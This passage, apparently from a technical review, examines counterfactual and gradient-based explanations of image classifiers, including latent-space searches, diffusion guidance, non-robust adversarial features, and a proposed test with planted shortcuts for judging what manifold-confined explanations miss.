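Dombrowski and colleagues first tested the method on points along a helix in three-dimensional space, where they could measure the distance to the true manifold. Over 1,000 searches, the median final distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient steps on the coordinates and 0.01 for steps on the latent code of a flow.

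They then applied flows to digits, faces, chest X-rays and pictures of a shopping mall:

- To turn a 4 into a 9, the search closed the gap at the top and kept the stroke width and slant.
- To make a classifier call a face blond, it changed mainly the hair.
- To turn a healthy X-ray into one with an enlarged heart, it brightened the centre of the picture.
- To raise a network's count of pedestrians, it added figures at the edge of the picture or over dark areas.

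Searches over pixels reached the same targets with unstructured noise.

Dombrowski and colleagues checked the results with simpler classifiers that they trained separately. These classifiers assigned latent counterfactuals to the target class far more often than they did pixel-based counterfactuals. The ten real images nearest to a latent counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often. Both tests measure whether the picture looks like its new class. A good flow could produce such pictures for almost any classifier, so the tests are weak evidence that the network being explained relies on heart size or hair colour.

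GANs scale to larger images, and the method produced convincing faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. But a GAN has no encoder, so one must first search for a latent code that reproduces the photograph. In some examples, the reproduced image was missing part of an arm or had an altered background before the counterfactual search began.

### Correcting the stretching

The latent metric M = JᵀJ, which measures how far a step in the code moves the image, can undo the stretching. If the search changes the code by ηM⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, the image moves by ηJM⁻¹Jᵀ∇f = ηP∇f. The toy gradient (0, 2, 1) then moves the image in the direction (0.4, 2, 0.8) instead of (2, 2, 4), so the second pixel again changes most.

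Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, with the metric JᵀJ + SᵀS from Arvanitidis and colleagues. SᵀS is large where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. Suppose it raises the entry of M for z₁ from 5 to 25. The step is then (0.08, 2, 0.16), so the search barely moves along z₁, the direction that leads away from the training data. A second version of the method measures distances in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of between pixels.

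In a small test on a surface with a hole in it, ordinary searches with a VAE and with a flow went straight across the hole, while the corrected search avoided it. Pegios and colleagues then turned to tables of personal data, with k = 5. For 7,859 people whom a classifier had correctly placed in the lower income group, they searched for changes that would move each one to the higher group:

| Steps | Search | Distance to nearest training example | Distance from original | Prediction changed |
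|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary | 0.20 | 2.22 | 99% |
| 50 | Corrected | 0.04 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 150 | Ordinary | 0.41 | 2.84 | 99% |
| 150 | Corrected | 0.05 | 1.14 | 97% |

The comparison at 50 steps overstates the corrected search's advantage, because the distances cover only successful cases and the corrected search failed on 30% of people. The ordinary search also kept moving after it had changed the prediction. When Pegios and colleagues compared the searches at equal confidence, the corrected one still stayed closer to the data but needed more steps. On a second dataset, about credit, the gain was small. After 150 steps, the distance to the nearest training example was 0.024 for the corrected search and 0.026 for the ordinary one, and the corrected search changed 93% of predictions, compared with 100% for the ordinary one.

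### Invisible changes on the manifold

A photograph generator can produce a far wider range of outputs than a five-dimensional decoder for census records. Zaher and colleagues argue in their work on perceptual geodesics that this range includes adversarial examples. If the generator can reproduce faint details, a search can change those details to fool the classifier while staying on the learned manifold. The corrected search does not prevent this if its metric treats such changes as small.

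This is why their distance matrix G comes from a separate, adversarially trained classifier, whose features should barely react to adversarial noise. They also replace the step-by-step search from the original with a search over a whole path:

1. Encode the original and any real image of the target class.
2. Find the geodesic between the two codes as Shao and colleagues do, but with distances between robust features.
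3. Let the far end of the path move too, and add the classification loss, with a weight that grows over time.
4. At intervals, find the images on the path that already belong to the target class, take the one closest to the original as the new end, and continue from there.

Zaher and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Robust FID is FID computed from the features of an adversarially trained network. The semantic margin is positive if a counterfactual lies among real images of the target class in robust feature space.

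| Method | FID (lower is better) | Robust FID (lower is better) | Semantic margin (higher is better) | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Latent search without a distance term | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Corrected search, pixel metric | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Corrected search, classifier's features | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

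REVISE changed the most predictions, but its counterfactuals were the furthest from real images of the target class. So a method's success at changing predictions is weak evidence of whether a person will see a meaningful difference.

Tests that use robust features favour a method that optimizes those features, although Zaher and colleagues used a different robust network for at least some of the tests. Their method also scored best on ordinary FID. Some of its advantage may come from its initial path, which already ends at a real image of the target class, while the other methods have to search for that class. The robust network also affects which changes the viewer sees, even though it plays no part in the decision being explained.

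### Guiding a diffusion model

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, met the same problem with the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model. Gradient search over its codes produced only imperceptible changes. They let the diffusion model shape the codes instead:

1. Encode the photograph and add noise to its code.
2. At each denoising step, predict the clean code, decode it, and compute how a change in the noisy code would raise the classifier's score for the target class.
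3. Compute the direction in which the diffusion model itself would move the code to make the image more typical of that class. It is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the class as an input.
4. At each position in the code, keep the classifier's gradient only if its angle to the diffusion model's direction is below a threshold, and set it to zero otherwise.
5. Combine the remaining gradient with a pull towards the original photograph, and take the denoising step.

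Farid and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a standard ResNet-50 classifier. The filter in step 4 improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class fell from 98.4% to 83.1%, so the removed gradients had helped many of them reach it. Farid and colleagues regard these gradients as adversarial noise, which is plausible for most of them. However, the filter would also remove gradients that reflect a mistaken association the classifier had actually learned, such as between a fish and the fingers holding it, if the diffusion model had not learned it too.

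One version describes the target class in words and uses Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, so it doesn't need the classifier's training data. It reached the target class in 84.4% of cases, with an FID of 21.0.

### Removing and adding class information

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not use the classifier's gradient. It treats a latent code as a mixture of class information, such as which digit an image shows, and everything else, such as the handwriting. To separate the two, it trains a flow that turns random noise into codes of a given class, using the classifier's predictions as the class labels.

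Running this flow backwards with the current class removes the class information from a code, and running it forwards with the target class adds that class's information. A full run in both directions would replace the class completely. Cao and colleagues instead make many partial runs, each adding a little of the target class, and stop when the classifier's prediction changes.

On a version of MNIST, this produced the target digit in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for gradient search in the same VAE. It also preserved the handwriting better: stroke thickness changed by 8% on average, compared with 17% for gradient search. Since the method needs only labels, it can explain classifiers that have no gradient, including people. Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a stand-in for a person judging whether a face is smiling. After 20 partial runs, 99.3% of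 the faces had changed category.

They also propose "reliable" counterfactuals, which continue past the point where the classifier changes its answer. For example, as an 8 gradually changes into a 6, the classifier may call it a 6 before it looks like one. An ordinary counterfactual stops there, while a reliable one continues until the image shows a proper 6.

Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on 20% of a collection of galaxy pictures, generated counterfactuals for it, labelled these with their target classes, and added them to the training data. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7% with ordinary counterfactuals and rose to 82.4% with reliable ones, so the reliable ones were better examples of their classes. But ordinary counterfactuals are more informative for someone who wants to understand the weak classifier, because they show images that it gets wrong. Changing such an image further,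 until it really belongs to the target class, hides the mistake.

### When the generator supplies the realism

In each of these methods, a network trained on real images determines what a realistic change looks like. The classifier only supplies a direction for the change, and a very crude one may be enough. Suppose a classifier tells 4s from 9s by the brightness of a single pixel in the gap at the top of a 4. The decoder can brighten that pixel only by closing the gap with a pen stroke, so a latent search produces a perfect 9. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognizes closed loops.

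The toy decoder shows the same effect. If the classifier's score is x₁, it depends only on the first pixel, and its gradient is (1, 0, 0). Multiplying by JJᵀ gives (1, 0, 2), so the third pixel changes twice as much as the first, even though it doesn't affect the score. Correcting for the stretching gives (0.2, 0, 0.4), which has the same proportions.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make this objection using a simple digit classifier that is over 90% accurate. They turned a 9 into a 7 in three ways. A pixel search produced an image almost identical to the 9, a search for confident predictions produced what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE produced a believable 7. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so its predictions provide no reason to prefer the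 believable image as a description of what it has learned.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose to take the realism from the classifier itself. As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, a classifier's scores imply a density of images for each class, proportional to exp(f(x)), where f is now the score for the target class before softmax. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could come from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it could come from the classifier's implied one. To measure unfaithfulness, they draw samples from the implied distribution, starting with random images and repeatedly applying

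x ← x + (ε²/2)∇f(x) + εr,

where r is fresh random noise and ε sets the step size. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples. Implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the target class.

ECCCo changes the input directly to minimize four terms: the classification loss, the distance from the original, the negative score −f(x), and a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to give each input a set of labels likely to include the right one. The set tends to be larger when the classifier is unsure, so the penalty favours inputs with a single likely label.

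The table compares three methods on a tabular housing dataset and on MNIST. The joint energy model is a classifier also trained to model its inputs. Lower values are better for both measures, but their scales differ between datasets.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, ordinary networks | Direct search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
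| Housing, joint energy models | Direct search | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, ordinary network | Direct search | 0.247 | 0.344 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |

The housing results support the objection. REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally realistic for both kinds of classifier, with scores of 0.58 and 0.59 (lower is more realistic), so a user could not have told from their realism which classifier had learned the data better. ECCCo's were much less realistic for the ordinary networks (1.94) than for the joint energy models (0.69). For the joint energy models, REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo, which suggests that a generator does little harm when the classifier has itself learned what the data look like.

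On MNIST, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was only 2% lower than REVISE's, and its images were much less realistic. A version of ECCCo that searches along the main directions of variance in the data came close to REVISE in realism (0.306) and had an unfaithfulness of 0.246.

The measure also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo raises the same score that guides the samples. Part of this score is arbitrary. Subtracting 10‖x − a‖² from every class score, for some fixed image a, would draw both the samples and the counterfactuals towards a without changing any decision. Training a joint energy model largely removes this arbitrariness, because it fits the implied density to real data, but most deployed classifiers are not trained this way.

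### Comparing classifiers and checking real photographs

A generator that makes every counterfactual look realistic can still be useful for comparing classifiers. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that one generator can serve many classifiers, because they train it separately. If two searches use the same decoder, starting code, settings and random draws, any difference between their results comes from the classifiers. For example, one search for "blond" might change the hair while the other changes the background. The realism of the images doesn't affect this comparison, because both are realistic.

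The comparison reveals only differences between classifiers on the learned manifold. At the toy image (1, 0, 1), the scores x₂ and x₃ give different steps, (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 4). But the score x₁² has the gradient (2, 0, 0), which JJᵀ also maps to (2, 0, 4). Since x₁² equals x₃ at every decoded image, both scores lead to the same search throughout, even though they use different pixels. Likewise, the classifier that looks at one pixel in the gap of a 4 could produce nearly the same 9 as one that recognizes the whole loop.

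Another way to answer the objection is to treat a counterfactual as a hypothesis and test it without the generator. Farid and colleagues did this for ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet. They generated counterfactual versions of misclassified photographs that the network classified correctly. For a young bald eagle, the main change was a white head, which these birds develop only as adults. Other counterfactuals suggested that the network mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

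They then collected 50 real photographs of each kind from the internet. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals. When they retrained its last layer on half of the photographs, the error rates on the other half fell by 40%, 32% and 16%. These results confirm that the network has trouble with these kinds of object, but they are weaker evidence for the cause, since young eagles also differ from adults in the colour of their bodies and tails.

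## What an explanation confined to the manifold can miss

A decoder can add evidence the classifier doesn't use, such as the pen stroke that turns a 4 into a 9. Confining an explanation to the manifold can also remove evidence the classifier relies on, including regularities it learned from real images. The argument for staying on the manifold is that an explanation should keep whatever training determined, so losing these regularities defeats the purpose of staying on it.

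### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that photographs contain regularities of this kind. The paper defines a feature as any function that computes a number from an image, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives when an attacker changes each image by up to a set distance, and non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation. A dog's ears are likely to be robust, while a texture too faint for a person to notice may not be.

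To find out whether classifiers learn from non-robust features, they built a training set in which almost nothing else agreed with the labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training photograph a target class, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes.
3. Change the photograph by a distance of at most 0.5, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
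4. Label the changed photograph with the target class, and train a new classifier on the results.

A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by about 0.009, or two of 256 brightness levels. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. Ilyas and colleagues then tested the new classifiers on unmodified photographs with correct labels. They did the same for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine kinds of animal.

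| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The shifted targets are the harder test, because they pair every visible feature with the wrong class. A classifier that had learned from ears and tails would give test photographs the shifted label, but on CIFAR-10 the classifier did this for only 16.2% of them. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to make the changes, the new classifier gave 65.5% of the test photographs the shifted label and 5.8% the correct one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

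Some of these changes may not be completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed what label a computer had given to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them.

### Patterns in the data that the decoder loses

The new classifiers often classified unmodified photographs correctly, so real photographs of different classes must differ in these faint patterns. The patterns are therefore part of how the data vary, and a classifier's response to them is not an accident of training. But projection removes that response from the explanation if the decoder has not learned the patterns.

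A simple model, also from Ilyas and colleagues, shows how much this can remove. Two classes have normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the best classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose the images vary in two perpendicular directions, one easy to see and one faint:

| | Visible direction | Faint direction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of each class centre from zero | 1 | 0.1 |
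| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Classifier's weight | 1 | 40 |
| Accuracy from this direction alone | 84% | 98% |
| Variance over both classes | 2 | 0.0125 |

A linear VAE with γ = 0.05 keeps the visible direction, whose variance exceeds γ, and drops the faint one. P then keeps the weight of 1 and removes the weight of 40, so the explanation shows only the less accurate of the two cues. With the true tangent directions, P would keep both.

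In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that real generative models neglect such patterns. They made a version of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, in which mainly the non-robust features matched the labels. They trained several kinds of network on it and measured how well a linear classifier could label test photographs from each network's internal features. A network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it achieved after training on the original photographs. For a diffusion model, the figure was only 14.1%, although it was 86.1% when the images contained robust features instead.

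Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts learned by training with labels, not "real" features. But someone explaining a classifier trained with labels wants to know about its shortcuts. The experiment is only suggestive for autoencoders, because a network can reproduce a pattern in its output without making that pattern easy for a linear classifier to read. A more direct test would be to pass the photographs that look mislabelled through the autoencoder before training the second classifier on them. If accuracy on unmodified photographs fell to the level of guessing, the autoencoder must have erased the patterns.

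Some faint changes that fool a classifier do seem to be accidents that don't exploit patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues call adversarial images of this kind "bugs". They take an image to be a bug if it fools the attacked network but gets no response from four others that they trained in the same way from different random weights. On CIFAR-10, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful images moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. They also designed adversarial images to leave the other networks unaffected. Classifiers trained on these images with the target labels were 11.3% and 7.8% accurate on unmodified photographs, which is no better than guessing.

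The comparison between networks suggests a way to separate learned patterns from accidents without a decoder. A component of the gradient that recurs every time a developer retrains the network probably comes from the data or the architecture, while one that changes each time is probably an accident. Projection with an imperfect decoder can't make this distinction, because it removes both kinds of component.

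Bordt and colleagues accept this loss when they make alignment with the tangent directions a necessary condition for an explanation. Ilyas and colleagues instead argue that methods which impose assumptions about what an explanation should look like hide features that the classifier uses to make predictions. A decoder imposes such assumptions too. In their view, explanations can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if developers change how they train the classifier.

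### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can also misclassify realistic images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for such errors in datasets of letters, clothing and faces. They knew the exact manifold for one dataset because they had generated its images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For the others, they trained a separate decoder for each class, using a VAE combined with a GAN.

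One attack encodes an image, changes each latent number by at most 0.3 to increase the classifier's error, and decodes the result. The decoder for 8s should produce only 8s, so any other label from the classifier is a mistake. One successful change removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

These errors became rarer as Stutz and colleagues added training images, and their frequency closely followed the ordinary test error on the letters. But ordinary attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often with many training images as with few. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization.

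Training constrains a classifier's scores at the training images, but its behaviour on the rest of the manifold depends on how well it generalizes, which weakens the claim that training fixes its behaviour there. With few training images, the part of a gradient tangent to the manifold may also be partly arbitrary. A latent search can reveal errors on the manifold, but viewers may overlook them if they assume a classifier must be reliable on any realistic image.

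The guarantee that a decoded 8 is still an 8 depends on the decoder. Some learned decoders produced irregular letters, and most of the supposed on-manifold errors for face images were not very realistic. A poor decoder can therefore make the classifier's behaviour off the manifold look like an error on it.

Stutz and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks moved the generated letters almost perpendicular to the manifold. This can be consistent with the finding that adversarial changes contain patterns from real images. The letters have six continuous transformation parameters and 784 pixels, so a random change has a tangent fraction of only about √(6/784) = 0.09. A change with a tangent fraction of 0.3, well above the random level, would still end about 95% of its own length away from the manifold. Clean printed letters also lack most of the faint textures that photographs contain.

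### Inputs unlike the training data

Once a classifier is in use, it will meet damaged, altered and unfamiliar images, and its behaviour off the manifold then determines its answers. The two-pixel classifiers from earlier show what a projected explanation misses. They all give the image (0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.5, and all have the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a faulty sensor turns the second pixel black. The projected gradient predicts that the score will fall to 0.25 in every case:

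| Classifier's score | Score at (0.5, 0) | Prediction from the projected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The full gradient predicts all three scores correctly. For a deep network, it would do so only for small changes, but it would at least describe the network in use.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains why networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function in each. There are no examples beyond the training data to create further boundaries, so the outermost regions and their linear functions extend indefinitely. Suppose the difference between two class scores starts at zero and grows by 2 for every unit of distance. Softmax then gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88 after one unit and 0.99995 after five, even though no training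 image is nearby.

Methods that work on latent codes have a further problem, because they explain the decoded image g(z) instead of the original x. If an X-ray contains an artefact from a new scanner, the autoencoder may return an X-ray without it. The explanation will then describe how the classifier responds to the decoded version, even though the artefact may have caused the diagnosis.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the methods rest on different assumptions. It is more useful to choose a method according to what one wants to know:

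| Question about the classifier | Suitable explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to small realistic changes? | Projected gradient | Which of several linked pixels the network uses |
| How does it respond to noise, damage or an attack? | Full gradient, or a search over pixels | Whether the response comes from the data or from chance |
| Which inputs does the program use? | Independent Shapley values | Whether the answer depends on inputs that never occur |
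| How much does a pixel reveal about the score? | Conditional Shapley values | Whether the network uses that pixel |
| What realistic image would get another label? | Search over latent codes | Whether the classifier or the decoder caused a visible change |

A doctor comparing two ordinary X-rays may need only the first or last of these, but a hospital deciding whether to install the classifier also needs the second.

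### Classifiers trained on reconstructions

Some of the main experiments, including those on the tangent fraction and on Manifold Integrated Gradients, could not have revealed a pattern lost by the autoencoder, because the classifiers were trained only on images the autoencoder produced. These conditions were also the most favourable for an explanation confined to the learned manifold.

Two classifiers can be about equally accurate while relying on different features, so high accuracy does not show that a classifier trained on reconstructions works like one trained on photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Bordt and colleagues reached 94.1% on reconstructions, close to the 95.3% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained on the original photographs with a different architecture.

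Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows how much filtering the training images can change a classifier. They altered CIFAR-10 to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way. It classified 85.4% of unmodified test photographs correctly. Under attacks that moved each image by up to 0.25, it classified 48.2% correctly, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photographs. Crawford and colleagues found a similar benefit against weak attacks, but almost none against strong ones.

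An autoencoder filters images differently, so this effect may be larger or smaller with reconstructions. It is still reason enough not to treat a retrained classifier as a copy of the original. A developer could run both classifiers on the original photographs before using the retrained one as a substitute. An explanation of the retrained classifier can't account for the original's answer on photographs where the two disagree, and they may have used different evidence even where they agree.

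### Tests that favour one answer

Deletion scores can't show whether the projected gradient explains a classifier better than the full gradient, because blanking out pixels moves the image off the manifold. Take the classifier 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), with the manifold x₁ = x₂. Turning the first pixel black lowers the score from 0.5 to −1, while turning the second black raises it to 1.5. The full gradient, (3, −2), correctly predicts these opposite effects, but the projected gradient, (0.5, 0.5), predicts that blackening either pixel lowers the score.

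The test favors a different explanation if a generative model fills the gap. The two pixels are always equal in real images, so the model restores the missing one from the other. The score therefore stays at 0.5 whichever pixel the test removes, and the two pixels appear equally important, as the projected gradient implies.

Kavak and Wachinger describe a more direct kind of circularity in DiffIG, a diffusion-based version of Integrated Gradients. DiffIG steers its paths with a network trained to predict an insertion and deletion score, and its developers evaluated it with that same score. The steering made little difference, since DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score without it.

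Judging explanations by their appearance favours those made with a decoder, the opposite bias to blanking, because a decoder makes almost any change look plausible. Srinivas and colleagues note that judging by appearance has already encouraged methods that produce striking maps independent of the model's behaviour.

### A test with planted shortcuts

A fairer test would give the classifier a known reason for its decisions and check whether the explanation finds it. To measure what the manifold restriction costs, the test needs one shortcut that the autoencoder keeps and another that it loses. With handwritten digits, it could work as follows:

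1. Choose two blank corners of the image. The strong mark brightens a 4-by-4 square in one corner by 0.5, and the faint mark brightens a square in the other by 0.1.
2. Train the autoencoder on digits in which each mark appears at random half the time. Then train a small network to detect each mark in the reconstructions. It should succeed with the strong mark and fail with the faint one.
3. Train three classifiers on the marked digits themselves, not on reconstructions. In the first training set the strong mark predicts the label, in the second the faint mark does, and in the third both marks appear at random.
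4. Add and remove the marks on test images to confirm which classifier relies on which mark.
5. Compute the share of each attribution that falls inside the marked squares, and compare it with the share for the third classifier.

The brightness values follow from the rule for a linear VAE. A mark that covers 16 pixels and appears half the time has a variance of 16 × 0.5²/4 = 1 if it is strong and 16 × 0.1²/4 = 0.04 if it is faint. With γ = 0.05, the VAE encodes only the strong one. The marks must appear at random in step 2 because otherwise a decoder could redraw a mark from the digit's shape without encoding it.

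A method confined to the manifold should find the strong mark. For the classifier that relies on the faint mark, the map may look the same as the map for the third classifier, and a user would then not know that the faint-mark classifier relies on a corner of the image. The test could also check whether comparing f(x) with f(g(z)) reveals this reliance.

Several studies cover part of this design. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes a counterfactual meant to turn a face from "not smiling" to "smiling". It left the smile unchanged and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark. The counterfactual could show this only because the generator could reproduce watermarks, so the example corresponds to the strong mark. Srinivas and colleagues used images of a digit and a letter, which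 also have a feature at a known location. Because the letter is irrelevant to the label, these images test for false alarms instead of missed shortcuts.

The mislabelled-looking photographs of Ilyas and colleagues most closely resemble the faint mark. The pattern planted in each one is known exactly, because it is the difference δ between the changed photograph and the original. The ratio ‖Pδ‖/‖δ‖ would measure how much of the pattern lies in the decoder's tangent directions. One could then compute attributions for the classifier trained on these photographs and measure how closely they match δ before and after projection. If the match disappeared, projection would have removed the pattern that the training labels depended on.
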